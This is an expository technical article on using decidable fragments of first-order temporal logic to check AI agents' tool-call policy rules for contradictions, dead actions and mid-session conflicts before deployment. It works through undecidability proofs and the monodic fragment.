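# Decidable fragments of first-order temporal logic for checking agent rule sets before deployment

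## Rules that bind tool-call arguments, and what to check before deployment

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task by calling tools, which are programs that look up an account, send a message or issue a refund, for example. Each call names a tool and supplies arguments, such as an account number or an amount. Whoever deploys the agent can add a policy engine, a program that sits between the model and the tools and allows or denies each call according to written rules. Some rules apply to a single call, such as a ban on refunds above a fixed sum. Others depend on the history of the session. An argument-binding rule, for example, requires an argument of one call to match a result of another, as in "Transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned."

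First-order linear temporal logic (FO-LTL) is a formal language in which argument-binding rules can be stated briefly and exactly. It combines temporal logic, which supplies operators such as "always" and "at some earlier time", with first-order logic, which supplies variables and the quantifiers "for every x" and "there is an x". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Prior developed temporal logic from the 1950s on, and in 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed the version that computer scientists mostly use. Before any agent runs, a program can check a rule set written in FO-LTL for rules that contradict each other or block a tool by accident. No algorithm can do this for every rule set in full FO-LTL, so logicians have studied decidable fragments, which are restricted sets of formulas for which one algorithm always halts with the right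 answer. How much a rule author can check in advance depends on whether the rules fit into such a fragment.

### Sessions as traces

A trace is the sequence of steps in one agent session, and each step holds zero or more events. An event is a name together with concrete values, such as transfer(a17) or close(t7). Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, model the behaviour of Android apps in the same way. For example, a text message to the number 1234 followed by a login becomes the trace {sms(1234)} {login("user")}.

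One tool call can produce more than one event. In the policy service described in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the engine records a request event when it authorises a call, a response event when the tool returns successfully, and an error event when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. A request event contains only what the model supplied, but a response event also contains what the tool returned, so an account number that the model made up cannot satisfy an argument-binding rule that matches on the response.

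### The language and its meaning

The smallest formulas of FO-LTL are event names applied to variables or constants, such as transfer(x) or close(t7), and equations such as x = y. Larger formulas build on these with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), the quantifiers ∀x (for every x) and ∃x (there is an x), and the temporal operators. A variable is free in a formula if no quantifier in the formula binds it. A rule is a formula with no free variables.

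Every trace has a domain, a non-empty set of values that variables can take, such as accounts, tickets, people, stock symbols or numbers. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) defines truth at a step n under an assignment, which gives each free variable a value. The formula transfer(x) is true at step n if that step contains a transfer event with the value assigned to x. The formula ∃x φ is true at step n if φ is true there for at least one value of x, and ∀x φ is true at step n if φ is true there for every value of x. Temporal operators change the step but not the assignment, so a formula can refer to the same value in different tool calls.

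| Formula | True at step n when | Example on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ is true at step n and at every later step | G ¬delete: no delete call, now or later |
| F φ | φ is true at step n or at some later step | F refund(t7): a refund of ticket t7 occurs now or later |
| X φ | step n+1 exists and φ is true there | X notify(t7): the next step holds a notification about t7 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some step m, which is n or later, and φ at every step from n up to m−1 | ¬send U review: a review takes place, and no message goes out before it |
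| P φ | φ is true at some step before n | P lookup(a17): an earlier lookup returned account a17 |
| φ S ψ ("since") | ψ is true at some step m before n, and φ at every step strictly between m and n | ¬transfer S approve: an approval came earlier, with no transfer between it and now |

A trace satisfies a rule if the rule is true at step 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers usually exclude the present step from both past and future operators, while computer scientists usually include it. The table mixes these conventions. F, G and U include the present step, but P and S exclude it because a rule about earlier calls should not count the call being checked.

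The domain stays the same throughout a trace. Artale and colleagues call this the constant domain assumption and describe it as the most general choice, since growing, shrinking and varying domains all reduce to it. An account that a customer opens halfway through a session therefore belongs to the domain from step 0, and an event open(x) can mark when it becomes usable. Because the domain is constant, "for every x, always" and "always, for every x" mean the same thing, so a "for every" at the front of a rule can go on either side of G.

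Agent sessions end, so finite traces are the natural model, but much of the theory deals with infinite traces, and a formula can mean different things on the two. For example, on an infinite trace G F log means that log calls keep occurring forever, while on a finite trace it means only that the last step contains a log call. Artale and colleagues translate the finite reading into the infinite one. They add a predicate for "time has ended", which is false of every value at first and, from some step on, permanently true of every value. They also rewrite each "until" so that it reaches its goal before that step. Some finite trace satisfies the original formula exactly when some infinite trace satisfies both the rewritten formula and the axioms for the new predicate. Their language has no past operators, but the translation also works for P and S, because from a step before the end they can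 reach only other steps before the end.

### Six rules

The following rules serve as running examples.

1. Transfer to account x only after a lookup returned x.
2. Sell n shares of stock s only after an approval of the same s and the same n.
3. Refund ticket x only after closing x.
4. After closing ticket x, never refund x.
5. Whoever pays an invoice must not have approved it, and somebody must have approved it.
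6. A refund may not exceed the original charge.

Rule 1 adapts an example from AWS and rule 2 one from AWS's *Temporal policies*; the originals, in a policy language called Dogwood, also require the earlier event to lie within the past hour. The first four rules look like this in FO-LTL:

- (1) ∀x G (transfer(x) → P lookup(x))
- (2) ∀s ∀n G (sell(s, n) → P approve(s, n))
- (3) ∀x G (refund(x) → P close(x))
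- (4) ∀x G (close(x) → G ¬refund(x))

In the first formula, lookup(x) stands for the response that returned x. AWS lists three short sessions, with the engine's decisions, that illustrate the formula. A transfer with no lookup before it breaks the rule. A lookup that returns account a, followed by a transfer to a, obeys it. A lookup that returns a, followed by a transfer to b, breaks it, because for x = b there is a transfer and no earlier lookup. The formula needs the quantifier to catch this third session. Propositional temporal logic has the same temporal operators but no variables, so it could only state "no transfer before some lookup", and the third session would pass.

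Writing a rule as a formula also shows what the English version leaves unspecified. Formula 2 lets a single approval of 100 shares cover any number of later sales of 100 shares. If each approval should cover only one sale, the right-hand side must be ¬sell(s, n) S approve(s, n), which means that an approval came earlier and no sale of the same stock and number occurred between that approval and the present sale. AWS has a one-time approval of this form for transfers, but without the matching arguments.

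Rules 5 and 6 each need something that the first four don't. In rule 5, "somebody must have approved it" refers to a person who is not named in the payment call, so the formula needs a "there is" after the G. Rule 6 compares two amounts, which can't be done with equality alone.

### Satisfiability and implication

A rule set is satisfiable if at least one trace obeys all its rules. The domain is part of the trace, so a procedure that tests satisfiability may choose any values for the domain. A rule set implies another rule if every trace that obeys the set also obeys that rule.

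Each question can be restated as the other using negation. Let R be the conjunction of the rules and ψ the further rule. A trace that obeys R but not ψ satisfies R ∧ ¬ψ, so R implies ψ exactly when R ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. If it is satisfiable, the trace found is a counterexample that whoever wrote the rules can read. In the other direction, R is unsatisfiable exactly when it implies a contradiction such as "a transfer to a17 both occurs and does not occur at step 0". One algorithm can therefore answer both questions, provided it can also handle ¬ψ. This condition will matter for fragments because negation changes the quantifiers. For example, the negation of rule 1 is ∃x F (transfer(x) ∧ ¬P lookup(x)), where "there is" has replaced "for every".

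Implication lets an author confirm a guarantee that no single rule contains. AWS gives an example with two rules in a chain: the agent may fetch a transaction history only after a balance lookup, and may transfer only after it has fetched a history. Do the two together ensure that no transfer happens without a balance lookup? Suppose a trace obeys both and has a transfer at step n with no lookup before it. By the second rule a history call lies at some step m before n, and by the first a lookup lies at some step before m, which is also before n. The supposition fails, so the implication holds. (If requests and responses are separate events, the argument needs one more premise, namely that no response occurs without an earlier request. Facts of this sort about the environment have to go into R next to the rules.)

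### Why satisfiability alone is too weak

All six rules restrict tool calls and none requires one, so a session in which the agent calls no tool obeys them all. Adding more prohibitions would not change this. A plain satisfiability test on a set of prohibitions therefore always returns "satisfiable" and does not show whether the agent can do its job.

The useful check is whether the rules can be satisfied together with a goal. For refunds, this means checking whether R ∧ F ∃x refund(x) is satisfiable, that is, whether a session can obey all the rules and contain a refund at some point. If it can't, refunds are a dead action, a tool call that no trace obeying the rules can contain. By the same negation as before, this happens exactly when R implies G ∀x ¬refund(x).

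Rules 3 and 4 fail this test together. Suppose some trace obeys both and contains a refund of ticket t7 at step n. Rule 3 requires t7 to have been closed at some earlier step m. Rule 4 then bans refunds of t7 from step m onward, including at step n, so no such trace exists. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and two teams could easily write one each. The two rules are still satisfiable together, by the empty session or by any session that closes tickets and refunds nothing.

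A rule author has to run this query for each tool, and sometimes for a combination of tools. The rules may allow each of two tools to be called in some session but never both in the same session. If a task needs both a refund and a transfer, the author therefore also has to run the query F ∃x refund(x) ∧ F ∃y transfer(y).

A single rule can make an action dead. The AWS documentation warns of this with a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer if another took place within the last minute. The rule works if it matches completed transfers. If it matched requests, it would also count the request being judged, and transfers would be "permanently forbidden". In FO-LTL, this is the difference between the strict past operator P, which excludes the present step, and a past operator that includes it. With the second operator, "no transfer if there is a transfer now or earlier" rules out even the first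 transfer.

A missing rule can have the same effect. The engine AWS describes denies calls by default and records a denied call as an error, not a response. If no rule permits balance lookups, the history never contains a lookup response, so rule 1 blocks every transfer. Circular prerequisites can also cause this problem. One AWS example permits a balance lookup only after a transfer request, while the example behind rule 1 permits a transfer only after a balance lookup. AWS pairs each with an unconditional permit for the other tool. An author who copied both conditional permits but left out the unconditional ones would make both tools unusable, because whichever was called first in a session would lack its prerequisite.

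### Conflicts that arise in the middle of a session

Here, a set of rules conflicts if the rules cannot all be obeyed, if they make an action dead (no compliant session can include it), or if they can leave a session that has complied so far with no compliant way to continue. Satisfiability tests find the first two kinds of conflict, but all of them can miss the third.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a ticket-booking process. A customer may pay at most once. After paying, the customer must eventually get the ticket, and nobody gets a ticket without having paid. Whoever pays must also accept the booking regulations, either before or after paying. No process may contain both a ticket and a cancellation. Suppose the customer pays, accepts the regulations and then cancels.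 Each rule can still be satisfied on its own, but the payment rule now requires a ticket and the exclusion rule forbids one, so no continuation satisfies both. The rules would have passed all the satisfiability tests, because every action occurs in some compliant session. A customer can pay, accept the regulations and get the ticket, or can simply cancel without paying.

Rule 4 can create the same trap without rule 3 if we add a rule that every ticket with a reported double charge must eventually receive a refund, ∀x G (double(x) → F refund(x)). If a double charge is reported on t7 and the agent then closes t7, the agent has not yet broken either rule but can no longer satisfy both. Forbidding the agent from closing tickets with an outstanding refund removes this trap but leaves another, because a double charge may be reported after the agent has closed the ticket.

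Such a situation can arise when a rule requires a future call, but Rules 1 to 6 cannot produce it by themselves. Each limits a call by what came before it or happens in the same step, so an agent that has complied so far can stop calling tools and remain compliant.

This conflict is harder to find because a satisfiability test only determines whether some trace obeys all the rules. Here we need to know whether *every* finite trace that has not irreparably broken any single rule has *some* continuation that obeys them all. For one given prefix, this is still a satisfiability problem. In the propositional case, Bauer and colleagues write the steps of the prefix as a formula, add the rule, and test whether the result is satisfiable. But there are infinitely many prefixes. In work on real-time systems, *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) calls a set of requirements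 rt-consistent if every finite trace that violates no requirement extends to an infinite trace that violates none, and points out that requirements that are each rt-consistent may not be rt-consistent together. For discrete time, it reduces the check to model checking in CTL, a temporal logic whose formulas can quantify over the possible continuations of a state.

Propositional rules can feasibly be checked for conflicts before deployment. De Giacomo and colleagues build a finite automaton for each rule and one for the whole set, and use them to monitor running processes. Because the automata exist before any process starts, a program can also search them for a reachable situation in which the rules can no longer all be satisfied together, although each could still be satisfied alone. This method does not work without modification when arguments can take infinitely many values, because a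 finite automaton cannot record which of infinitely many tickets the agent has closed.

### Checking rules and checking a trace

Checking rules at run time is easier because the policy engine evaluates them on one finite trace, the session up to the present call. For rule 1, it searches the recorded lookups for the account in the current transfer request and can ignore accounts that don't appear in the session. Bauer and colleagues build this restriction into their language, where a quantifier ranges only over values in the current step of the trace. The language therefore can't express some policies, such as one about all phone numbers that are not in a contact list, but it can still express rules 1 to 4 because each begins with a call that fixes the values.

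In that language, evaluating a formula on a given finite trace is PSpace-complete, meaning that an algorithm can do it with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and that the problem is as hard as any with such an algorithm. Satisfiability is undecidable. Propositional formulas, which have no first-order variables, can be evaluated on a trace in time proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the trace, and their satisfiability is PSpace-complete. Checking propositional rules before deployment therefore takes more computation than checking a trace, but it is still possible.

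Some monitors also determine whether later calls could change a verdict. De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish four verdicts on a rule while a process is running: permanently violated, currently violated but repairable by later calls, permanently satisfied, and currently satisfied but still open to violation. The permanent verdicts are claims about all continuations, so monitoring them at run time brings back the difficulty of satisfiability. Bauer and colleagues prove that no monitor for their first-order language can detect every permanent violation. Their own monitor is sound but incomplete, so any violation it reports is real, but it may miss others.

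Even perfect evaluation at run time would not reveal the faults described above early enough. Under rules 3 and 4, an engine correctly denies every refund, so a single session cannot show whether the agent keeps requesting the wrong refund or the rules permit none. A trap like the one with the double charge becomes visible only once a session is caught in it, and an engine that can only allow or deny calls cannot make the missing refund happen. Repairing the rules at that stage is also disruptive in the service that AWS describes, because adding or changing a history-dependent rule invalidates the sessions open under that engine, and the agents have to start again with an empty history.

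## Why no procedure can check every rule set

Logicians usually prove that no algorithm solves a problem by showing that such an algorithm would also solve another problem that is known to have none. For FO-LTL, they often use a tiling problem. A tile is a square with a colour on each edge and a fixed orientation. Given finitely many tile types and unlimited copies of each, the question is whether tiles can fill a quadrant, a grid that extends without end to the right and upwards from a corner, so that touching edges always have the same colour.

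No algorithm can determine for every set of tile types whether the tiles can fill the quadrant, because tiles can imitate computer programs. In the simplest construction, which also prescribes the tile in the corner, each row represents a program's memory at one moment, and the matching colours force the row above to represent the memory one instruction later. If the program halts, no tile fits into the next row, so the tiles fill the quadrant exactly when the program runs forever. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it runs forever.

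### Tickets and steps as a grid

A short rule set can describe such a grid, with one column per ticket and one row per step. The version below simplifies an encoding from *Undecidability of QLTL and QCTL with two variables and one monadic predicate* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2021). Every value counts as a ticket. The event next(x, y) means that ticket y is directly to the right of ticket x, and A(x) or B(x) means that ticket x has a tile of type A or B at the current step. The example has only these two types, coloured so that a tile fits only beside, above or below one of the other type, as on a chessboard.

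| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | ∀x ∃y next(x, y) | At step 0, every ticket has a next ticket. |
| Permanence | ∀x ∀y (next(x, y) → G next(x, y)) | A link that exists at step 0 holds forever. |
| One tile | ∀x G ((A(x) ∨ B(x)) ∧ ¬(A(x) ∧ B(x))) | Every ticket has exactly one tile at each step. |
| Sideways | ∀x ∀y G (next(x, y) ∧ A(x) → B(y)), and the same with A and B exchanged | Linked tickets have matching tiles at each step. |
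| Upward | ∀x G (A(x) → X B(x)), and the same with A and B exchanged | A ticket's tile matches its tile at the following step. |

For other tile sets, Successor and Permanence stay the same. The remaining rules list the new tile types and which types fit to the right of and above each one. One more rule, ∃x A(x), requires tile A in the corner.

Suppose some infinite trace obeys these rules. Let a₀ be any ticket, or one with tile A at step 0 if the corner rule is present. By Successor, there is a ticket a₁ to its right, a ticket a₂ to the right of a₁, and so on without end. By Permanence, these links hold at every step. The tile that ticket aᵢ has at step n goes in column i, row n. Neighbours match along rows by Sideways and along columns by Upward, so the tiles fill the quadrant.

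Conversely, if the tiles can fill the quadrant, we can build a trace that obeys all the rules. Its tickets are the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, each number i is linked to i+1 at every step, and ticket i at step n has the tile from column i and row n. The rule set is therefore satisfiable exactly when its tile types can fill the quadrant, so an algorithm that decided satisfiability for all of FO-LTL would also decide the tiling problem.

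The tickets a₀, a₁, a₂, … need not all be different. The chessboard tiles need only two tickets, each to the right of the other and each alternating between A and B. Other tile sets can fill the quadrant only in patterns that never repeat, and their rule sets need infinitely many tickets.

### A tile that recurs forever

Whether a given set of tiles can fill the quadrant is undecidable, but a program can detect every set that cannot. If the tiles cannot fill the quadrant, there is some finite square that they cannot fill. A program can try every arrangement on a 1×1 square, then on a 2×2 square and so on, until it finds that square. If the tiles can fill the quadrant, the program never stops.

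Adding the rule ∃x G F A(x) removes even this possibility. The rule requires some ticket to have tile A infinitely often. With that ticket as a₀, the question becomes whether the tiles can fill the quadrant with A appearing infinitely often in the leftmost column. A failure need not show up in any finite square, because A could still appear later.

David Harel proved in 1986 that this recurrent tiling problem is Σ¹₁-complete. A problem belongs to the class Σ¹₁ if its answer is yes exactly when some infinite sequence of numbers meets a given condition, where the condition may quantify only over single numbers. Recurrent tiling belongs to Σ¹₁ because the sequence can list the tiles in the quadrant, and the condition can require that all neighbours match and that above every row there is another row with A in the leftmost column. A problem is Σ¹₁-hard if algorithms can translate every problem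 in the class into it, and Σ¹₁-complete if it also belongs to the class.

By comparison, showing that a program halts only requires finding the number of instructions after which it stops, and a search will find that number if it exists. For a Σ¹₁-hard problem, no search is guaranteed to confirm every "yes" answer or to confirm every "no" answer. Even a device that correctly answered every question about halting would not make the problem decidable. Logicians call such problems highly undecidable.

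### The two ingredients

No support team would write these rules, but they combine two ingredients that also occur in ordinary ones.

The permanent link is one of them. Permanence applies the operator G to next(x, y), which has two free variables, so it ties a pair of values at one step to the same pair at all later steps. Sideways also has G in front of two free variables, but only because of how it is written in the table. Since the domain is constant, its quantifiers can move inside G, leaving no free variables under the operator. Permanence can't be rewritten this way because it refers to the pair at two different times. Without Permanence, all links may disappear after step 0, so only the bottom row has to match sideways.

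Undecidability also depends on the "there is" in Successor, which requires a further ticket for every ticket already introduced. Without Successor, a trace with one ticket and no links obeys the remaining rules as long as the tiles can form a single column. A program can test this by checking whether some sequence of tile types, each fitting on top of the one before, returns to its first type.

Giving up either ingredient leads to decidable fragments. In *Decidable fragments of first-order temporal logics* (2000), Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev introduced the monodic fragment, where a formula that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free variable, and proved several parts of it decidable. Chomicki and Niwiński had studied the other restriction for rules on the history of a database in *On the feasibility of checking temporal integrity constraints* (1995). Checking takes exponential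 time if all quantifiers are universal and stand outside the temporal operators, but it becomes undecidable if even one quantifier may stand inside a temporal operator. Rule 5, on invoices, has such a quantifier in "somebody must have approved it".

The data that rules refer to can also introduce a permanent link, such as a fixed table of which customer owns which account. Konev, Wolter and Zakharyaschev point out in *Temporal logics over transitive states* that a single two-place relation that never changes rules out even a semi-decision procedure, although the formulas otherwise use only two variables and one-place predicates. A rule set that applies temporal operators only to formulas with at most one free variable may therefore still fall outside the decidable fragments if it refers to such a table.

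### What logicians have proved about FO-LTL

Logicians established the main negative result about full FO-LTL, its incompleteness, in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Rybakov and Shkatov cite papers on it by Andréka, Németi and Sain (1979), Szałas (1986), Szałas and Holenderski (1988), Abadi (1989) and Merz (1992). A formula is valid if every trace satisfies it, and incompleteness means that no proof system with computer-checkable proofs can prove every valid formula. If a complete system existed, a program could generate all its proofs one after another and eventually reach a proof of any given valid formula.

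First-order logic is also undecidable, but it has a complete proof system, so if a set of first-order sentences implies another sentence, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. FO-LTL has no complete proof system. Whatever fixed proof method is used, a rule set may imply the safety property its author cares about without the method being able to prove it.

Szałas and Holenderski proved in *Incompleteness of first-order temporal logic with until* (1988) that the logic is incomplete for a language with equality and the operators "always", "sometimes", "next", "until" and "at next". Their stronger theorem covers every vocabulary of predicates and functions, so the logic remains incomplete even for agents that have only a few tools.

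Later work looked for the smallest fragments that are still undecidable. Ordinary first-order logic becomes decidable if formulas may contain only two variables, or if every predicate has only one argument. Konur (2010), in *A Survey on Temporal Logics*, reports that the temporal version remains undecidable even under both restrictions. Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev proved in 2000 that the valid formulas of this fragment are not recursively enumerable, meaning that no program can list exactly those formulas. The theorem also holds over finite domains. Hampson and Kurucz, in *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting*, describe the fragment as highly undecidable over various linear timelines.

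The grid above relied on the two-place event next(x, y), which Rybakov and Shkatov replace with the formula F (from(x) ∧ to(y)), built from two one-place events here called from(x) and to(y). Ticket y then counts as the one to the right of x if from(x) and to(y) occur together now or at some later step. At each step of the trace, from(x) and to(y) occur for just one pair (x, y) of neighbouring tickets, in the order (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. Every pair of neighbours recurs infinitely often and no other pair appears, so at every step the formula is true of exactly the neighbouring pairs. The temporal operator F can replace a two-place event because it has two free variables in its scope.

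In 2021, Rybakov and Shkatov showed that satisfiability remains Σ¹₁-hard with a single one-place predicate and still only two variables. Their method spreads each row of the grid over several steps and uses timing to tell the old events apart. For the chessboard tiles, the old events are A, B, from and to, the one remaining event is called ping, and each row takes seven steps. At the first step of a row no ticket has a ping, and at the next two steps every ticket has one. This pattern occurs nowhere else, so it marks where a row starts. Each of the other four steps belongs to one of the old events, and a ticket has a ping there exactly if that event applied to it in that row.

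If rules may apply temporal operators freely to two variables, even an agent with one tool that takes one argument can have rule sets that no algorithm can check. Making checking decidable therefore requires restricting the form of the rules, because restricting the tools isn't enough. However, the proof needs infinitely many tickets. Rybakov and Shkatov leave open which fragments are the smallest undecidable ones when the domain must be finite.

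### Why ending every session does not help

Real sessions end, and each step contains finitely many tool calls. The grid meets neither condition, so one might hope that satisfiability becomes decidable when every trace is finite.

Checking whether a rule set is satisfiable would remain undecidable even if every session had only one step. A rule without temporal operators concerns only step 0, so it is satisfiable on a one-step trace exactly when it is satisfiable as a sentence of ordinary first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is satisfiable.

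Limiting each session to finitely many values doesn't help either, although it can change the answer. Suppose that every approver has a superior, that a superior's superior is also a superior, and that nobody is their own superior:

- ∀x ∃y above(y, x)
- ∀x ∀y ∀z (above(z, y) ∧ above(y, x) → above(z, x))
- ∀x ¬above(x, x)

Suppose a rule set requires an approver whose chain of superiors never ends and never returns to the same person. These rules can be satisfied with infinitely many people but not with finitely many. A checker that allows infinite domains would therefore accept them, even though no real session can obey them. Restricting the checker to finite domains doesn't make every rule set checkable, because by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every first-order sentence whether it has a finite model.

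Bauer and colleagues use this theorem to prove satisfiability undecidable in their monitoring language. To translate a first-order sentence into a rule, they add a one-place event that marks the values of the intended domain and restrict every quantifier to marked values. They also require at least one value to be marked and all other events to take only marked values as arguments. The sentence then has a finite model exactly when the rule is satisfiable, and a single step with finitely many events is enough to satisfy the rule.

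These arguments can put all the complexity in a single step. The grid construction shows that satisfiability can also be undecidable when each step is simple, if sessions are finite but have no fixed maximum length. The rules use tickets to represent a program's memory cells, mark one ticket as the last cell instead of requiring a next ticket for every ticket, and require the program to start at step 0 and halt at some later step. A finite session that obeys these rules exists exactly when the program halts. Satisfiability becomes decidable if the rule set's author fixes both a maximum number of steps and a maximum number of values, because only finitely many sessions then remain, apart from differences in the values' names.

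### Monitors that anticipate violations

The undecidability of satisfiability is also why no monitor for the language of Bauer and colleagues can detect every permanent violation. For any rule φ that contains only future operators, the rule X φ requires φ to hold from the next step on. What happens at step 0 does not affect whether φ can hold afterwards, so after one step X φ is permanently violated exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. A monitor that always reported permanent violations at once would therefore decide whether φ is satisfiable.

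A single built-in condition can make rule checking undecidable, even when the monitor knows the domain and has a program for that condition. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which starts from a list of pairs of strings and asks whether some sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, gives the same text when the left-hand strings are joined as when the right-hand strings are joined. For example, the pairs (1, 10) and (01, 1), taken in that order, give 101 on both sides. Checking whether a given text is a solution is easy, but no algorithm can determine for every list whether a solution exists. The corresponding rule requires an event whose argument is a solution. An agent policy has the same form if it requires a document that passes a validation program, since testing one document may be easy even when nobody can tell whether any document would pass.

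For propositional rules, Bauer and colleagues note that an existing model checker, a program that tests whether all runs of a finite system obey a formula, can serve as an anticipating monitor. To do so, it checks a system that repeats the session so far and then allows any steps. With first-order rules, model checking remains decidable, in exponential space, if the system has finitely many states. But a system that allows any steps with arbitrary arguments is no longer finite. Bauer and colleagues credit Chomicki with a proof that, even for a single fixed formula, the set of prefixes of traces that satisfy it need not be recursively enumerable.

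A monitor that checks each obligation separately can miss a violation. Suppose a customer reports a double charge on ticket t7 and the agent then closes t7. One rule now requires the agent to refund t7, and another forbids it. The monitor starts a submonitor for each obligation and reports a violation only if one of them fails on its own. The duty could still be met if there were no ban, and the ban could still hold if there were no duty, so both submonitors remain undecided even though no continuation can satisfy both rules.

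Rules 1 to 6 don't have this difficulty. They never require a future call, so a violation becomes unavoidable only when it actually occurs.

### What a checker can still do

Undecidability means that no single algorithm halts with the right answer for every rule set, but an algorithm can still answer correctly for very many of them. A program can also find proofs like the short one that used Rules 3 and 4 to show that refunds were a dead action. Rybakov and Shkatov point out that first-order logic has long been used successfully in computer science despite being undecidable, and that applications need sufficiently expressive decidable fragments more than they need the whole logic to be decidable.

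A semi-decision procedure, which always halts for one of the two answers but may run forever for the other, is also possible in some settings:

| Setting | Can a search confirm every satisfiable rule set? | Can a search confirm every unsatisfiable rule set? |
|---|---|---|
| One step, any number of values | No | Yes, by looking for a proof of a contradiction |
| Finite sessions, finitely many values | Yes, by trying all sessions in order of size | No |
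| Infinite traces, any number of values | No | No |

Finite sessions with finitely many values come closest to what agents do. A program can search these by trying all sessions with one step and one value, then all with at most two steps and two values, and so on. If some session obeys the rules and contains a refund, the search eventually finds it. If refunds are a dead action, the search may never stop. It may also never stop when it looks for a violation of a guarantee that the rules imply. The search can therefore show that a tool is usable or that a guarantee fails, but confirming a dead action or a valid guarantee requires a proof.

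A similar search over domain size is possible when traces are infinite. In *On Finite Domains in First-Order Linear Temporal Logic*, Kuperberg, Brunel and Chemouil study whether a formula has a model with at most n values, though time may be infinite. This question is decidable for each n, with a complexity that depends on the logic and on how the problem is encoded. A program can therefore try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It would succeed at n = 2 for the chessboard rules, but it would run forever on tile sets that fill the quadrant only without repetition, because their rule sets are satisfiable only with infinitely many tickets.

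## Rules that follow one value: the monodic fragment

Rules 1, 3 and 4 each connect two tool calls through a single value, either an account or a ticket. In the monodic fragment of FO-LTL, due to Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev, a formula carries at most one value at a time from one step to another. A formula is monodic if every subformula that begins with G, F, X or P, or has the form φ U ψ or φ S ψ, has at most one free variable. A monodic formula may relate any number of values within a single step.

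To test whether a rule is monodic, an author first moves each "for every" at the front inside the outermost G, which is valid because the domain is constant. The formula under that G then has no free variables, so the result depends on the temporal operators further in.

| Rule | Deciding subformula | Free variables | Monodic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transfer only after a lookup | P lookup(x) | x | Yes |
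| 2. Sell only after an approval of the same stock and number | P approve(s, n) | s, n | No |
| 3. Refund only after closing | P close(x) | x | Yes |
| 4. No refund after closing | G ¬refund(x) | x | Yes |
| 5. The payer has not approved the invoice | P approve(y, i) | y, i | No |
| 5. Somebody has approved the invoice | P ∃z approve(z, i) | i | Yes |
| 6. No refund above the original charge | P charge(x, b) | x, b | No |

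Rule 5 has two parts. To check that the payer did not approve the invoice, a formula has to refer to the same person and the same invoice at the current step and at earlier ones. To check that somebody approved it, only the invoice has to stay the same. The "there is" inside P puts this second part outside the universal rules that Chomicki and Niwiński studied, but monodicity doesn't restrict quantifiers.

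Negating a formula doesn't change its free variables, so the negation of a monodic rule is also monodic. One procedure can therefore test for satisfiability, implication and dead actions.

### Fields that a rule does not mention

Real tool calls have more arguments than the running examples show. A transfer may have a recipient, an amount and a memo, and a lookup may return an account number together with its owner and balance. Written out in full, rule 1 is:

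∀x G (∃a ∃m transfer(x, a, m) → P ∃o ∃b lookup(x, o, b))

The variables o and b stand for the fields that the English rule leaves out, and each is bound by a "there is". The subformula that begins with P therefore still has x as its only free variable, and the rule stays monodic however many fields the tools have.

An author can often remove the extra fields. If some rules mention only the recipient of a transfer and others only the sender, the author can replace the full call with two one-place events, to(x) and from(y). The rule set then needs one more formula, G (∃x to(x) ↔ ∃y from(y)), because every transfer has both a recipient and a sender. This replacement doesn't change which rule sets are satisfiable, as long as no rule mentions both fields of the same call. Given any recipients and senders at a step, a transfer from each sender to each recipient produces exactly those events.

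### Types, runs and quasimodels

The decision procedure searches for a finite summary of a trace. The summary records which kinds of value exist at each step and how a value of one kind can continue at the next step.

A *type* describes one value at one step. For each subformula of the rule set with at most one free variable, the type contains either the subformula or its negation, and it must respect the meaning of "not" and "and". Artale and colleagues replace each outermost temporal subformula with a new predicate, called a surrogate, so that a type can treat statements about other steps as plain facts. For example, P close(x) becomes a predicate that we can call closedBefore(x). A type may contain closedBefore(x) even if no one has closed the ticket, and a later part of the procedure checks whether it is true.

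A *state candidate* is the set of types that occur among all the values at one step. It is realisable if some snapshot, an ordinary first-order structure without time, contains at least one value of every type in the set and no value of any other type. For types t₁, …, tₖ, this means that the following sentence is satisfiable, where tᵢ(x) is the conjunction of all the formulas in type tᵢ:

∃x t₁(x) ∧ … ∧ ∃x tₖ(x) ∧ ∀x (t₁(x) ∨ … ∨ tₖ(x))

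The sentence contains no temporal operators, so this is a question of ordinary first-order logic. The types in a state candidate must also agree on every subformula without free variables, because such a subformula is true or false for the step as a whole. If the rules name a particular value, such as t7, the state candidate also includes that value's type.

Realisability matters when a rule relates two values within a step. Suppose that a refund of ticket x needs the signature of somebody who has completed a training course:

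∀x G (refund(x) → ∃y (signs(y, x) ∧ P trained(y)))

This rule is monodic because only y is free after P. A state candidate is not realisable if some ticket in it receives a refund but no value has the fact "trained earlier", because no snapshot can then contain the signature.

A *run* follows one value through the session by choosing one type from the state candidate at each step. Along a run, each surrogate must agree with the formula it stands for. The type at step n contains closedBefore(x) exactly when the type at some earlier step contains close(x). If the type at step n contains the surrogate for F refund(x), the type at that step or a later one must contain refund(x). A value that the rules name must keep its name throughout the run.

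A *quasimodel* consists of a sequence of realisable state candidates and a set of runs. Every type in every state candidate must lie on some run, and the rule set must be true at step 0. A trace that obeys the rules exists exactly when a quasimodel exists. Writing down the type of each value at each step is enough to turn such a trace into a quasimodel.

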